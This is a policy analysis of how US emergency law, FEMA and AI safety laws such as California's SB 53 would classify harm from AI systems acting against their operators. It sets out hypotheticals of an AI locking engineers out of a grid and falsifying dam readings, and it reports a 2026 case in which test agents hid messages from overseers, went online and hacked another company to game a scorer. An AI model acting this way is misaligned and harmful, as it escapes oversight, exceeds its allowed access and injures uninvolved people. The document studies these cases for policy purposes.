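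Congress defined both terms in 1974 and changed the definitions in 1988. The Congressional Research Service compared the two versions in a June 2026 report.

| | 1974 | 1988 to the present |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Any event on a long list, from hurricanes to explosions, "or other catastrophe" that requires federal emergency assistance | "Any occasion or instance" in which the president determines that a state needs federal help to save lives, protect property, health and safety, or avert a catastrophe |
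| Major disaster | Any event on the same list, "or other catastrophe", if the president finds the damage severe enough | "Any natural catastrophe" or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion", if the president finds the damage severe enough |

In 1974 the definitions of "emergency" and "major disaster" covered much the same events. Since 1988 almost anything the president thinks requires federal help has counted as an emergency, but a non-natural event can be a major disaster only if it is a fire, flood or explosion.

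Neither definition mentions intent. The flooded town below the dam could receive major disaster aid whether a storm, old concrete or a bomb released the water. A chlorine leak couldn't be declared a major disaster, whether the valve corroded or a saboteur opened it, unless there was also a fire or explosion. So the distinction between accidents and attacks, which the SNRA uses to group events, doesn't affect which events are eligible for aid.

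Congress narrowed the definition of a major disaster after a dispute over how presidents used the law. In August 1978 President Carter declared an emergency at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on an old chemical dump. Record rainfall had exposed waste drums and left pools of noxious liquid in yards and basements. In 1980 he declared another emergency when thousands of boats brought Cuban refugees to Florida. An official from Congress's audit office told senators that these declarations had caused considerable controversy over whether the law covered "nonnatural catastrophes", and that his office wanted Congress to clarify the law.

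### What presidents granted and refused

The Congressional Research Service describes several requests that show how presidents have applied the definitions.

| Event | Cause | President's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heat wave, 1980 | Weather | Refused Missouri a major disaster declaration |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Tanker hit a reef | Refused Alaska an emergency declaration |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Attack on a federal building | Declared an emergency, then a major disaster |
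| TWA Flight 800, 1996 | Fuel tank exploded in flight | Refused New York a major disaster declaration |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Infectious disease | Declared a nationwide emergency, then major disasters in all 50 states |
| East Palestine derailment, 2023 | Wheel bearing overheated on a freight train | Refused Ohio a major disaster declaration |

The Oklahoma City bombing was an attack, but also an explosion, so it could be declared a major disaster. The explosion that killed all 230 people on TWA Flight 800 met the same part of the definition, but President Bill Clinton refused the request to declare it one. The Congressional Research Service doesn't give his reason. He may have refused because the plane fell into the sea, leaving New York with little to rebuild.

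It is harder to explain why Alaska was refused an emergency declaration after the Exxon Valdez spill. The tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska only months after Congress had widened the definition of an emergency to include any kind of event. The mayor of Valdez told a House subcommittee that the town had been turned down because the disaster was man-made. That would have been a good reason to refuse a major disaster declaration, but not an emergency declaration. Either officials applied the wrong test or President George H. W. Bush used his discretion.

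A natural cause doesn't guarantee aid either. The 1980 heat wave and drought killed more than a thousand people, but presidents have historically not made declarations for extreme heat. Covid-19, by contrast, was the first infectious disease to be declared a major disaster under the Act. President Trump approved those declarations although no one had settled where the virus came from.

These cases show that an event can fit the definition and still receive no declaration. They can't show how often presidents refuse aid after accidents, because the Congressional Research Service was studying FEMA's work outside the Stafford Act and looked for incidents that had no declaration.

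A government can prepare for a hazard without a declaration. The all-hazards approach worked much as intended in the late 1990s, when officials worried that computers storing years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. President Clinton set up a council on the problem in February 1998, and FEMA led its emergency services group. FEMA had to help states prepare for several systems failing at once in different places, and was responsible for a special supplement to the general federal response plan.

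### What an AI-caused blackout or data loss could receive

None of these cases involved an AI system, so what follows is an inference from the wording of the Act.

Suppose a utility tells an AI system to cut the cost of running a regional grid. The system disconnects several cities at times of high demand, then locks out the engineers who try to reconnect them. The blackout couldn't qualify as a major disaster by itself, because it isn't natural and isn't a fire, flood or explosion. The president could declare an emergency, which would help pay for hospital generators and shelters. President George W. Bush declared one in New York after the blackout of August 2003.

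The answer changes if the system's actions lead to one of the three listed events. If an overloaded transformer sets fire to a neighbourhood, the fire could count as a major disaster. So could a flood that happened because the AI system kept a reservoir too full in order to earn more from hydroelectric power. A shop worker who lost a month's wages might be eligible for disaster unemployment aid after the fire or the flood, but not after the blackout.

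Data loss fits the Act less well. If an AI system deleted the records that a state's hospitals and ambulances rely on, lives would be at risk and the president could declare an emergency. If it deleted a bank's customer records, the losses might reach billions of dollars, but FEMA would have little to do. Nobody would need rescue or shelter, and FEMA's repair grants go to governments and some non-profits, not to banks.

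None of this would depend on whether officials saw the AI system as a faulty machine or as something closer to an adversary.

FEMA could still help without a declaration, as it did after the East Palestine derailment, when it sent staff to coordinate the response and check on families door to door. It deployed 11 times for disasters of this kind in 2022 and 2023. But another agency generally has to reimburse FEMA for such work, and FEMA can reduce its help if it needs the staff elsewhere. At the start of the 2025 hurricane season, only 12% of FEMA's incident workforce was available for new disasters.

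### Who takes charge

The kind of event matters more when federal agencies decide who leads.

| Kind of incident | Who leads the federal work |
|---|---|
| Declared emergency or major disaster | FEMA coordinates |
| Oil spill | Usually the Coast Guard on the coast and the Environmental Protection Agency inland |
| Suspected terrorism | The FBI investigates, while DHS coordinates the wider response |
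| Significant cyber incident | The FBI, DHS and the intelligence agencies each lead part of the work |
| Other incidents without a declaration | An agency that the president names or the agencies involved agree on |

Oil spills have their own plan, the National Contingency Plan, which puts a federal official in charge of the response. In most other disasters, local officials lead and ask for help when they need it. The two approaches conflicted in 2010, after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig released more than 200 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Admiral Thad Allen, who led the response, said that trying to reconcile the two plans during a major disaster was "not a good business practice".

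In 2001 the FBI led "crisis management" for terrorism, which meant dealing with the attack and whoever was behind it, and FEMA led "consequence management", which meant dealing with the damage. In 2003 President George W. Bush's directive HSPD-5 merged the two under the Secretary of Homeland Security, but left criminal investigations of terrorism to the Attorney General, who usually acts through the FBI.

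President Obama's directive PPD-41, issued in July 2016, sets out a third arrangement for cyber incidents. The FBI leads "threat response", which includes gathering evidence and finding whoever is responsible. DHS leads "asset response", which means helping victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident by the danger to computers, networks and data, and doesn't require an attacker. An AI system that locked engineers out of a power grid would probably meet that definition, even though the same event would have no clear place in the SNRA. The FBI's role would suit the event less well, because its agents could check whether an intruder had taken over the system, but would have nobody to pursue if they found none. Responders would then need to stop the system and find out why it acted as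 it did, and the people best able to help might work for the company that built it.

President Obama issued another directive, PPD-44, in November 2016 for incidents that fit none of these arrangements. It acknowledges that agencies' roles can be unclear when no established law covers an incident. The Department of Energy might be the obvious lead agency for an AI-caused blackout, because it already coordinates federal help with restoring power, but the choice would be less obvious if an AI system were disrupting hospitals, banks and a water company at the same time.

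### When nobody knows the cause

Officials often have to start work before they know what they are dealing with. HSPD-5 allows for this. The Secretary of Homeland Security must coordinate the federal response if any one of four conditions applies:

- another federal agency asks for help;
- state and local authorities are overwhelmed and ask for help;
- more than one federal agency is substantially involved;
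- the president orders it.

None of the four conditions depends on the cause, so the Secretary could start coordinating help after a blackout while engineers were still arguing over whether a software fault, a hacker or an AI system had caused it.

Investigators looking for a fault and those looking for a criminal may want the same evidence for different purposes. When TWA Flight 800 exploded, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, led the inquiry and worked closely with the FBI because of fears of terrorism. They found no evidence of an attack. Under a rule Congress wrote for such cases in 2000, the NTSB has priority in an accident investigation until the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds that the event may have been an intentional crime. The FBI then takes over.

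That rule suits plane crashes because a crash usually results from either a fault or a crime. An AI system acting against its operators could leave evidence of both. Its logs might show a changed password, a falsified gauge reading and a disabled alarm, which would look like a human intruder's work even though no human intended them. PPD-41 is probably the better model here because the FBI and DHS can work at the same time, without either waiting for the other to determine the cause.

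Rules don't help much if responders don't use them. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the government had a plan for terrorist incidents, but the people responding were generally unaware of how it could help them. Senator Barbara Mikulski asked who was in charge of the decontamination. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency answered that the Office of Homeland Security had overall responsibility, but that the on-site coordinator was in charge there, which in the Senate meant the Sergeant at Arms. The Capitol Police had managed the first days without a proper command structure, and their board eventually hired an outside consultant to run the response.

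### The move away from all-hazards planning

The rules on leadership have been under review since March 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The order made it federal policy for states, local governments and individuals to play a larger part in preparedness. In it, he told officials to review five preparedness and response policies, including HSPD-5, PPD-8 and PPD-44, and to recommend changes that would "move away from an all-hazards approach".

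The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* notes that PPD-41 wasn't on the list. But the government's December 2024 draft plan for responding to cyber incidents was meant to draw on HSPD-5 and PPD-8, so changes to either could still affect it.

PPD-8 appears to still be in force. The order called for a review rather than a repeal, and the Congressional Research Service described the directive in June 2026 without mentioning any withdrawal. The 2026 grant programmes also require THIRA. Even if President Trump withdrew PPD-8, the 2006 reform law would still require a national preparedness goal and a system for meeting it.

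The order also called for a National Risk Register, which would identify and quantify "natural and malign risks" to the country's infrastructure and the people who use it. Officials were to use the figures to guide federal budgets, intelligence work and investment by states and companies. They had 240 days from the order, until 13 November 2025, to coordinate the register's development. As of early December 2026, the White House doesn't seem to have published it.

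The phrase "natural and malign" leaves no obvious place for accidents. A dam collapse caused by old concrete, for example, is neither. The order's examples of risks are cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather, none of which has to involve a technological accident. The officials compiling the register may well read the phrase more broadly, since it would be strange to assess risks to infrastructure without considering accidental failures.

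The case for including an AI system that acts against its operators would be even weaker. The register could count it as malign if the word covered anything harmful. If the word covered only people with bad intentions, the register would include hackers who use AI but leave out an AI system that locks out its own engineers. The register would also need a numerical estimate of the risk, and the SNRA's experts couldn't agree on the losses from ordinary cyber attacks.

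The White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* in June 2026, about a year after the order's deadline. The strategy says the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and treats the register as still to be implemented.

The administration argues mainly that disasters cost taxpayers more each year and that the federal government has become the main bearer of risk, even for routine incidents. In its view, states have less reason to prepare for predictable problems if the federal government will pay for the damage, and communities may rebuild things that are just as vulnerable as before. The administration wants to spend money where it would reduce risk most and reserve federal help for events that no state can manage alone.

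This argument has some merit. The number of emergencies and major disasters still receiving federal support rose from 495 in July 2022 to 710 in June 2025, and a state that expects help with every flood has less incentive to move houses off a flood plain. But the argument is about who should pay, and it doesn't show that planning for every kind of hazard is a mistake. The White House contrasts the all-hazards approach with a "risk-informed" one, although the two have long been used together, for example in the SNRA.

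The strategy also calls for risk estimates based on realistic assessments "rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This is sensible advice for a county weighing floods against asteroid strikes, but it is less helpful for new technology, because any failure that hasn't happened yet is speculative to some extent. The Year 2000 problem was also unprecedented, although engineers could point to the faulty code and knew the date when it would matter.

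Officials could easily use this wording to leave out an AI system that shuts down a power grid against its operators' wishes. They could also argue for including one, because the strategy warns against preparing only for a repeat of the latest disaster, and a blackout across several states is the kind of event it reserves for the federal government. The strategy discusses AI as something to build and use, but not as a possible source of disasters.

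### FEMA's new definition and the future of aid

Gardner reports that in September 2026 FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as coordinating emergency services "to protect life, property, and continuity of operations". The International Association of Emergency Managers' *Principles of Emergency Management* (2007) had used a broader definition, under which communities "reduce vulnerability to hazards and cope with disasters". The new definition does not explicitly mention reducing vulnerability, for example by repairing a dam's concrete before it cracks.

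FEMA's wording doesn't refer to the cause of an emergency, so it doesn't exclude one caused by an AI system. "Continuity of operations" might even cover a hospital that has lost its records. But preventing the loss would more likely be someone else's job, because emergency services mostly help after something has gone wrong.

A memorandum can't change the law, and FEMA's legal mission still covers all hazards. Congress has defined emergency management to include preparing for and mitigating natural disasters, terrorism and "other man-made disasters". NEMA (2026), the association of state emergency management directors, reports that in December 2025 a federal court ordered FEMA to reverse the "Hamilton Memo", an attempt to cut the agency's work. The case concerned the termination of a grant programme for reducing disaster damage.

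States have a more immediate worry about money. Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Hamilton told state officials in October to build up reserves so they could handle most disasters without federal help. A month earlier, Brown's *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (2026) reported that the administration's approach left states unsure what support they could count on. Josh Morton, the president of the emergency managers' association in the United States, wrote in IAEM's *Looking Back at 2026 National Emergency Management Awareness Month* (2026) that the changes at FEMA had raised difficult questions about the support communities depend on.

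Some critics think the administration is moving too slowly. In *Last Chance*, David Richardson (2026), a former acting head of FEMA, discusses a leaked plan to wind down routine disaster aid within six months. He supports the aim but expects the plan to fail because states have come to depend on federal money and political appointees are afraid to cut FEMA's headquarters staff. He puts that staff at about 6,000 and says 1,000 would be enough.

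If routine aid ends, a state would have to pay for a small AI-caused blackout itself, as it would for a small flood. In a large disaster, a state hit by a hurricane could still ask for a major disaster declaration, but a state whose grid an AI system had shut down could normally ask only for an emergency declaration, which provides no federal money for lasting repairs.

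## Where US laws and agencies have placed harmful AI behaviour

The SNRA's event list, FEMA's guide and the Stafford Act leave open where an AI system acting on its own belongs, partly because the people who wrote them weren't thinking about AI. Since 2022, Congress, DHS, California and the White House have each had to address harm from new technology, and they have categorized it differently.

### The DHS guidelines for critical infrastructure

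In April 2024 DHS published safety and security guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, which President Joe Biden had called for in a 2023 executive order on AI. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* lists the three types of risk they cover: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a branch of DHS, identified these types after analysing AI risk assessments by the federal agencies responsible for 16 sectors of the economy.

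An attack using AI is a form of misuse. IBM's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes it as using AI "to automate, enhance, plan or scale physical or cyberattacks" against infrastructure. In an attack targeting an AI system, someone interferes with a system that the infrastructure relies on, for example by manipulating its algorithm. A design or implementation failure is a mistake that people make in building or installing an AI system and that could make infrastructure malfunction, according to a summary by the security company Duo.

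In the imaginary dam example, a man who uses an AI system to break into the gate controls has carried out an attack using AI. If he instead feeds false readings to the dam's own AI system so that it opens the gates, he has attacked an AI system. There was no attacker behind the revenue-seeking system that falsified the water gauge, so that case can only be classed as a design or implementation failure.

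That is a fair description of how the problem arose, but it puts the revenue-seeking system in the same group as the program that confused feet with metres. An engineer couldn't tell from the group's name that the revenue-seeking system, once corrected, could look for another way to keep the reservoir full.

The guidelines are also hard to apply when an AI system at one company breaks into another company's network without anyone telling it to. The first company has had a design failure, but to the second the incident looks like an attack using AI, even though no person was behind the attack.

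The guidelines were only advice, so a utility could legally ignore them. DHS used the same three categories in a voluntary framework later that year (Security Today, *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. DHS doesn't seem to have announced whether it has withdrawn the guidelines.

### The law on global catastrophes

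The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 deals with much larger events that could set back civilisation around the world. Under *6 U.S.C. § 822*, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the administrator of FEMA must coordinate an assessment of these risks. The first report was due within a year and later ones every ten years, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal policy.

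A version of the bill that reached the Senate in 2022 gave examples of the risks it covered: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from new technologies. The list doesn't name AI, but AI is an obvious candidate for the last item.

That item's wording reverses the SNRA's order of questions because it starts with the technology and covers both intentional and accidental harm. An official could include an AI system that acts against its operators without having to decide whether the system can intend anything.

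RAND carried out the assessment for DHS and published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It treats AI as one of six hazards, along with asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and severe climate change. RAND considered how AI could make some of the other catastrophes more likely and whether people could lose the ability to direct their own affairs.

Giving AI its own entry lets risk assessors avoid classifying it as either an accident or an adversarial threat. But the entry mixes misuse, ordinary faults and loss of control, which call for different precautions. For example, arrests can help stop people from using AI to design germs, but they don't correct an AI system's badly chosen objective.

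The scale of these events also limits how useful the assessment is to an emergency manager. If an AI system cut off a state's electricity for a week, it would cause a serious disaster in that state without threatening civilisation.

### California's definitions

California has gone further than the federal government in giving emergency managers a role in dealing with harmful AI behaviour. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The act requires AI developers to report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

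The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| Incident | Harm needed before it counts |
|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), or changes or steals them | A death or bodily injury |
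| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | A death or bodily injury |
| A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased |

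The deception entry excludes deceptive behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Without this exclusion, a developer that tested its models thoroughly would have more to report than one that didn't.

A catastrophic risk must also involve the model doing one of three things. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyber attack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. The first is misuse, while in the other two the AI system acts on its own.

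Comparing the model with an imaginary human helps officials focus on what it did instead of what it intended, but the crimes on the list still depend partly on intent. Someone who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant by mistake isn't a thief. If an AI system moved a customer's money to the wrong account, a court would have to decide whether to imagine a dishonest human or a confused one. The entry on evading control avoids this difficulty because it doesn't refer to any crime.

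Legislators described catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" in the law's opening findings, and gave AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. This resembles the division between attacks and accidents. They didn't say which category loss of control belongs to, but it is presumably a malfunction, since it needs no malicious user. The classification has no practical effect, because a developer must report all four kinds of incident in the same way.

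### How the definitions apply to the dam

Suppose the revenue-seeking system at the dam runs on a frontier model. If it lets the reservoir overflow and one person breaks a leg, the developer has to report a loss of control. That is a lower threshold than the SNRA's, which counts a dam failure as a national-level event only if someone dies.

If the engineers notice the false gauge readings in time and nobody is hurt, the developer probably doesn't have to report anything. The system deceived the company that runs the dam, but the deception entry covers only deception of the developer. If the system had instead hidden its behaviour from the developer's monitoring, and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer would have to report it even though no water had escaped.

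If an AI system locked out a bank's staff and destroyed records worth $900 million, the financial loss would fall short of the $1 billion threshold, and if no one was injured, the incident wouldn't count as a loss of control either. The SNRA's threshold for attacks on data was also $1 billion.

The law doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer has some room to judge what counts. If a model ignored one command to stop but obeyed the second, and someone was injured in between, the developer could argue that it had regained control promptly or had never lost it.

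### What developers report and who sees it

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A 15-day deadline is too long to help organise an evacuation, so the ordinary reports mainly help the state learn what is going wrong.

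The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents. In the dam example, the water company could report the incident, but only the model's developer would have to.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These assessments matter for loss of control because a developer may run its newest system on its own computers for months before releasing it to customers.

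Cal OES collects the reports through its cyber security centre, whose web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to the reporting portal. The choice is sensible because the centre's staff know about computers, but a report of a flood caused by an AI system would be filed as a cyber security matter. FEMA's planning guide puts cyber attacks in the human-caused group, and staff used to looking for an intruder might be slow to accept that no intruder was involved.

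Cal OES doesn't seem to have published the number of incidents developers reported in 2026, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that the state would share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with parts removed. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined details from the reports.

A total of zero in that summary wouldn't show that AI systems had behaved well. Three of the four entries require actual harm, so a developer could have many near misses in a year without having to report any.

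### Pressure to widen the California law

California's AI safety law had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this omission a mistake.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters describes the order as a response to alarm over rogue AI incidents and says it revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, his office announced further steps towards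 mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

In a separate review required by the law, the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department invites comments on them on its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The definitions need attention because they rely on the number of calculations used in training, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, those models could fall below the threshold.

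But the department doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines whether a near miss counts. The law's whistleblower section, *Labor Code section 1107*, has a slightly wider definition. It also covers smaller general-purpose models and counts a theft of model weights that damages property without hurting anyone, but it still counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

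Like California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

### The proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared three proposals that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would put AI under a different department from FEMA. None would override stronger state laws.

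The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, contains the most about AI systems acting on their own. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, meaning people other than the developer and its customers. As third parties, the families living below the dam might be able to claim compensation from the developer.

"Unintended" here presumably means unintended by the developer. On that reading, the draft treats a goal-directed system much as the law treats a chemical tank that leaks into a neighbour's garden, so the families wouldn't have to prove that the AI system had any motives. This is close to the accident group, although the draft doesn't distinguish the revenue-seeking system from the program that confused its units, since it would cover both equally well.

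The other two proposals focus on what developers must do before anything goes wrong. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated its own draft law. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), citing Politico, reports that it would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from the model developing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyber attack or escaping its developer's control. The figures and the list are close to California's, and escape from control is again listed separately.

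Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He is mainly concerned with the government's powers, but the thresholds are also a problem because a regulator would have to judge before release whether a model was likely to escape control and hurt more than 50 people, with no record of such disasters to work from.

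### The White House task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, on 4 October 2026. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

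At that meeting, the task force agreed to ask the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists three areas for the report to evaluate:

- cyber security and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes;
- "model control and accountability".

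An AI system that acts against its operators seems to belong in the third area. If it shut down a power grid, it would also belong in the first, because that area describes what is damaged and the third describes what goes wrong. The advisers could reasonably discuss the same blackout under both areas. That does no harm in a report, but anyone adding up the losses could count them twice.

The task force also plans a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Unless those applications hurt someone, California's law would have required a report only if the model had deceived Anthropic in a way that showed a greater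 risk of catastrophe. The federal system could therefore cover much smaller incidents, depending on how officials define "other problems". The task force didn't discuss new rules at its first meeting.

Emergency managers have little visible part in this work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, a defence official, is in charge of building the reporting system. CISA, which devised the three types of risk in the 2024 guidelines, was still missing from public discussions of the task force in early November, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Utilities that already work with CISA might not know whom to call if an AI system locked them out of their own controls.

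### The attention given to misuse

Misuse has been easier for the government to investigate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested chatbots and found that four major ones generated plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the power grid. In November 2026, Carey (2026) reported the finding in *GAO: AI-generated attack plans raise preparedness questions for first responders*, and a senator plans a hearing in January.

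This finding fits the existing hazard groups. If someone carries out one of the plans, a person has caused harm on purpose, so the event belongs in the human-caused group whether the plan came from a chatbot or a library book. The FBI knows to look for the attacker, and states already have THIRA targets for sharing intelligence and stopping suspects.

Misuse is also simpler to test, because an auditor can type a request and read the answer. Testing whether an AI system would act against its operator requires giving it a long task, access to tools and some reason to disobey, and the system might still behave differently if it detected signs of a test.

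California's law has nearly the opposite emphasis. Its only entry for misuse covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A city blackout that did $2 billion of damage would meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk if a frontier model caused it without supervision, but not if a hacker used the model and supervised it throughout. A chatbot's plan for blowing up a substation would also fall outside the definition because it involves none of those weapons, although a federal auditor and a fire chief would be right to worry about it.

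### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Groups used | Place for an AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| DHS guidelines, 2024 | Attacks using AI; attacks on AI systems; failures in design and implementation | Failure in design or implementation |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 (Senate version) | Examples listed by subject, such as pandemics, nuclear war and emerging technologies | Emerging technologies, whether intentional or accidental |
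| RAND's assessment, 2024 | Six hazards, including AI | AI, together with misuse and ordinary faults |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Four kinds of reportable incident; the findings mention malicious uses and malfunctions | Loss of control, deception of the developer, or a catastrophe caused by unsupervised or uncontrolled behaviour |
| SAFE AI Act draft, 2026 | Unintended actions against third parties | Unintended action, together with ordinary faults |
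| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Biological weapons; cyber attacks; escape from the developer's control | Escape from control, or a cyber attack |
| White House task force, 2026 | Cyber security and infrastructure; biosecurity and dual use; model control and accountability | Probably model control and accountability |

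## Whether the accident group can hold an AI system acting against its operators

Most of these laws and guidelines date from before July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, without any person telling them to. Because the break-in is well documented, it is a better test of the three hazard groups than an imaginary dam.

### The July 2026 break-in

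OpenAI had no quarrel with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into test software by a specified method and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of these exercises, and some may have had no solution.

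OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some found ways to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

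The agents produce written reasoning as they work, and the investigators searched it for apparent motives. The table covers 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most of these agents had more than one apparent motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer (the program that marks the exercises) or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
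| To gain shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Agents had found a shortcut to the right answers within hours. But they assumed the scorer would also check how they got the answers and fail them for cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

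The attack lasted about two and a half days and ended on 13 July. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's internal systems, where a security alert exposed them on 19 July.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to rely on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. One of the models involved in the attack did much of this reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The figures in the table are therefore rough, though the overall findings are similar to OpenAI's own.

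California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

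### The argument for calling it an accident

The official documents don't discuss this kind of case, but their definitions support a simple argument:

1. The accident group covers harm from things people made, provided nobody intended the harm.
2. An AI system is a thing people made.
3. Nobody intended the harm.
4. So the harm belongs in the accident group.

Hardly anyone would dispute that people make AI systems. The other two premises need more care.

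DHS's lexicon says that accidental hazards come from negligence, error or unintended failure. A system can fail as a whole even when its parts do what their designers intended, so "failure" can still apply when agents did difficult work well, though it seems odd to say that the agents themselves failed. In 1993 a Lufthansa plane ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two people died. Its computers had held back some of the braking equipment because they hadn't yet registered that the plane was on the ground. The crash was clearly an accident, even though the computers were following a rule that the designers had included to stop the equipment from deploying in flight.

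In OpenAI's case, the controls on its agents failed. The company ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers or the monitoring of written reasoning that it used on much of its other work. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. An error in training had also rewarded some increasingly elaborate cheating.

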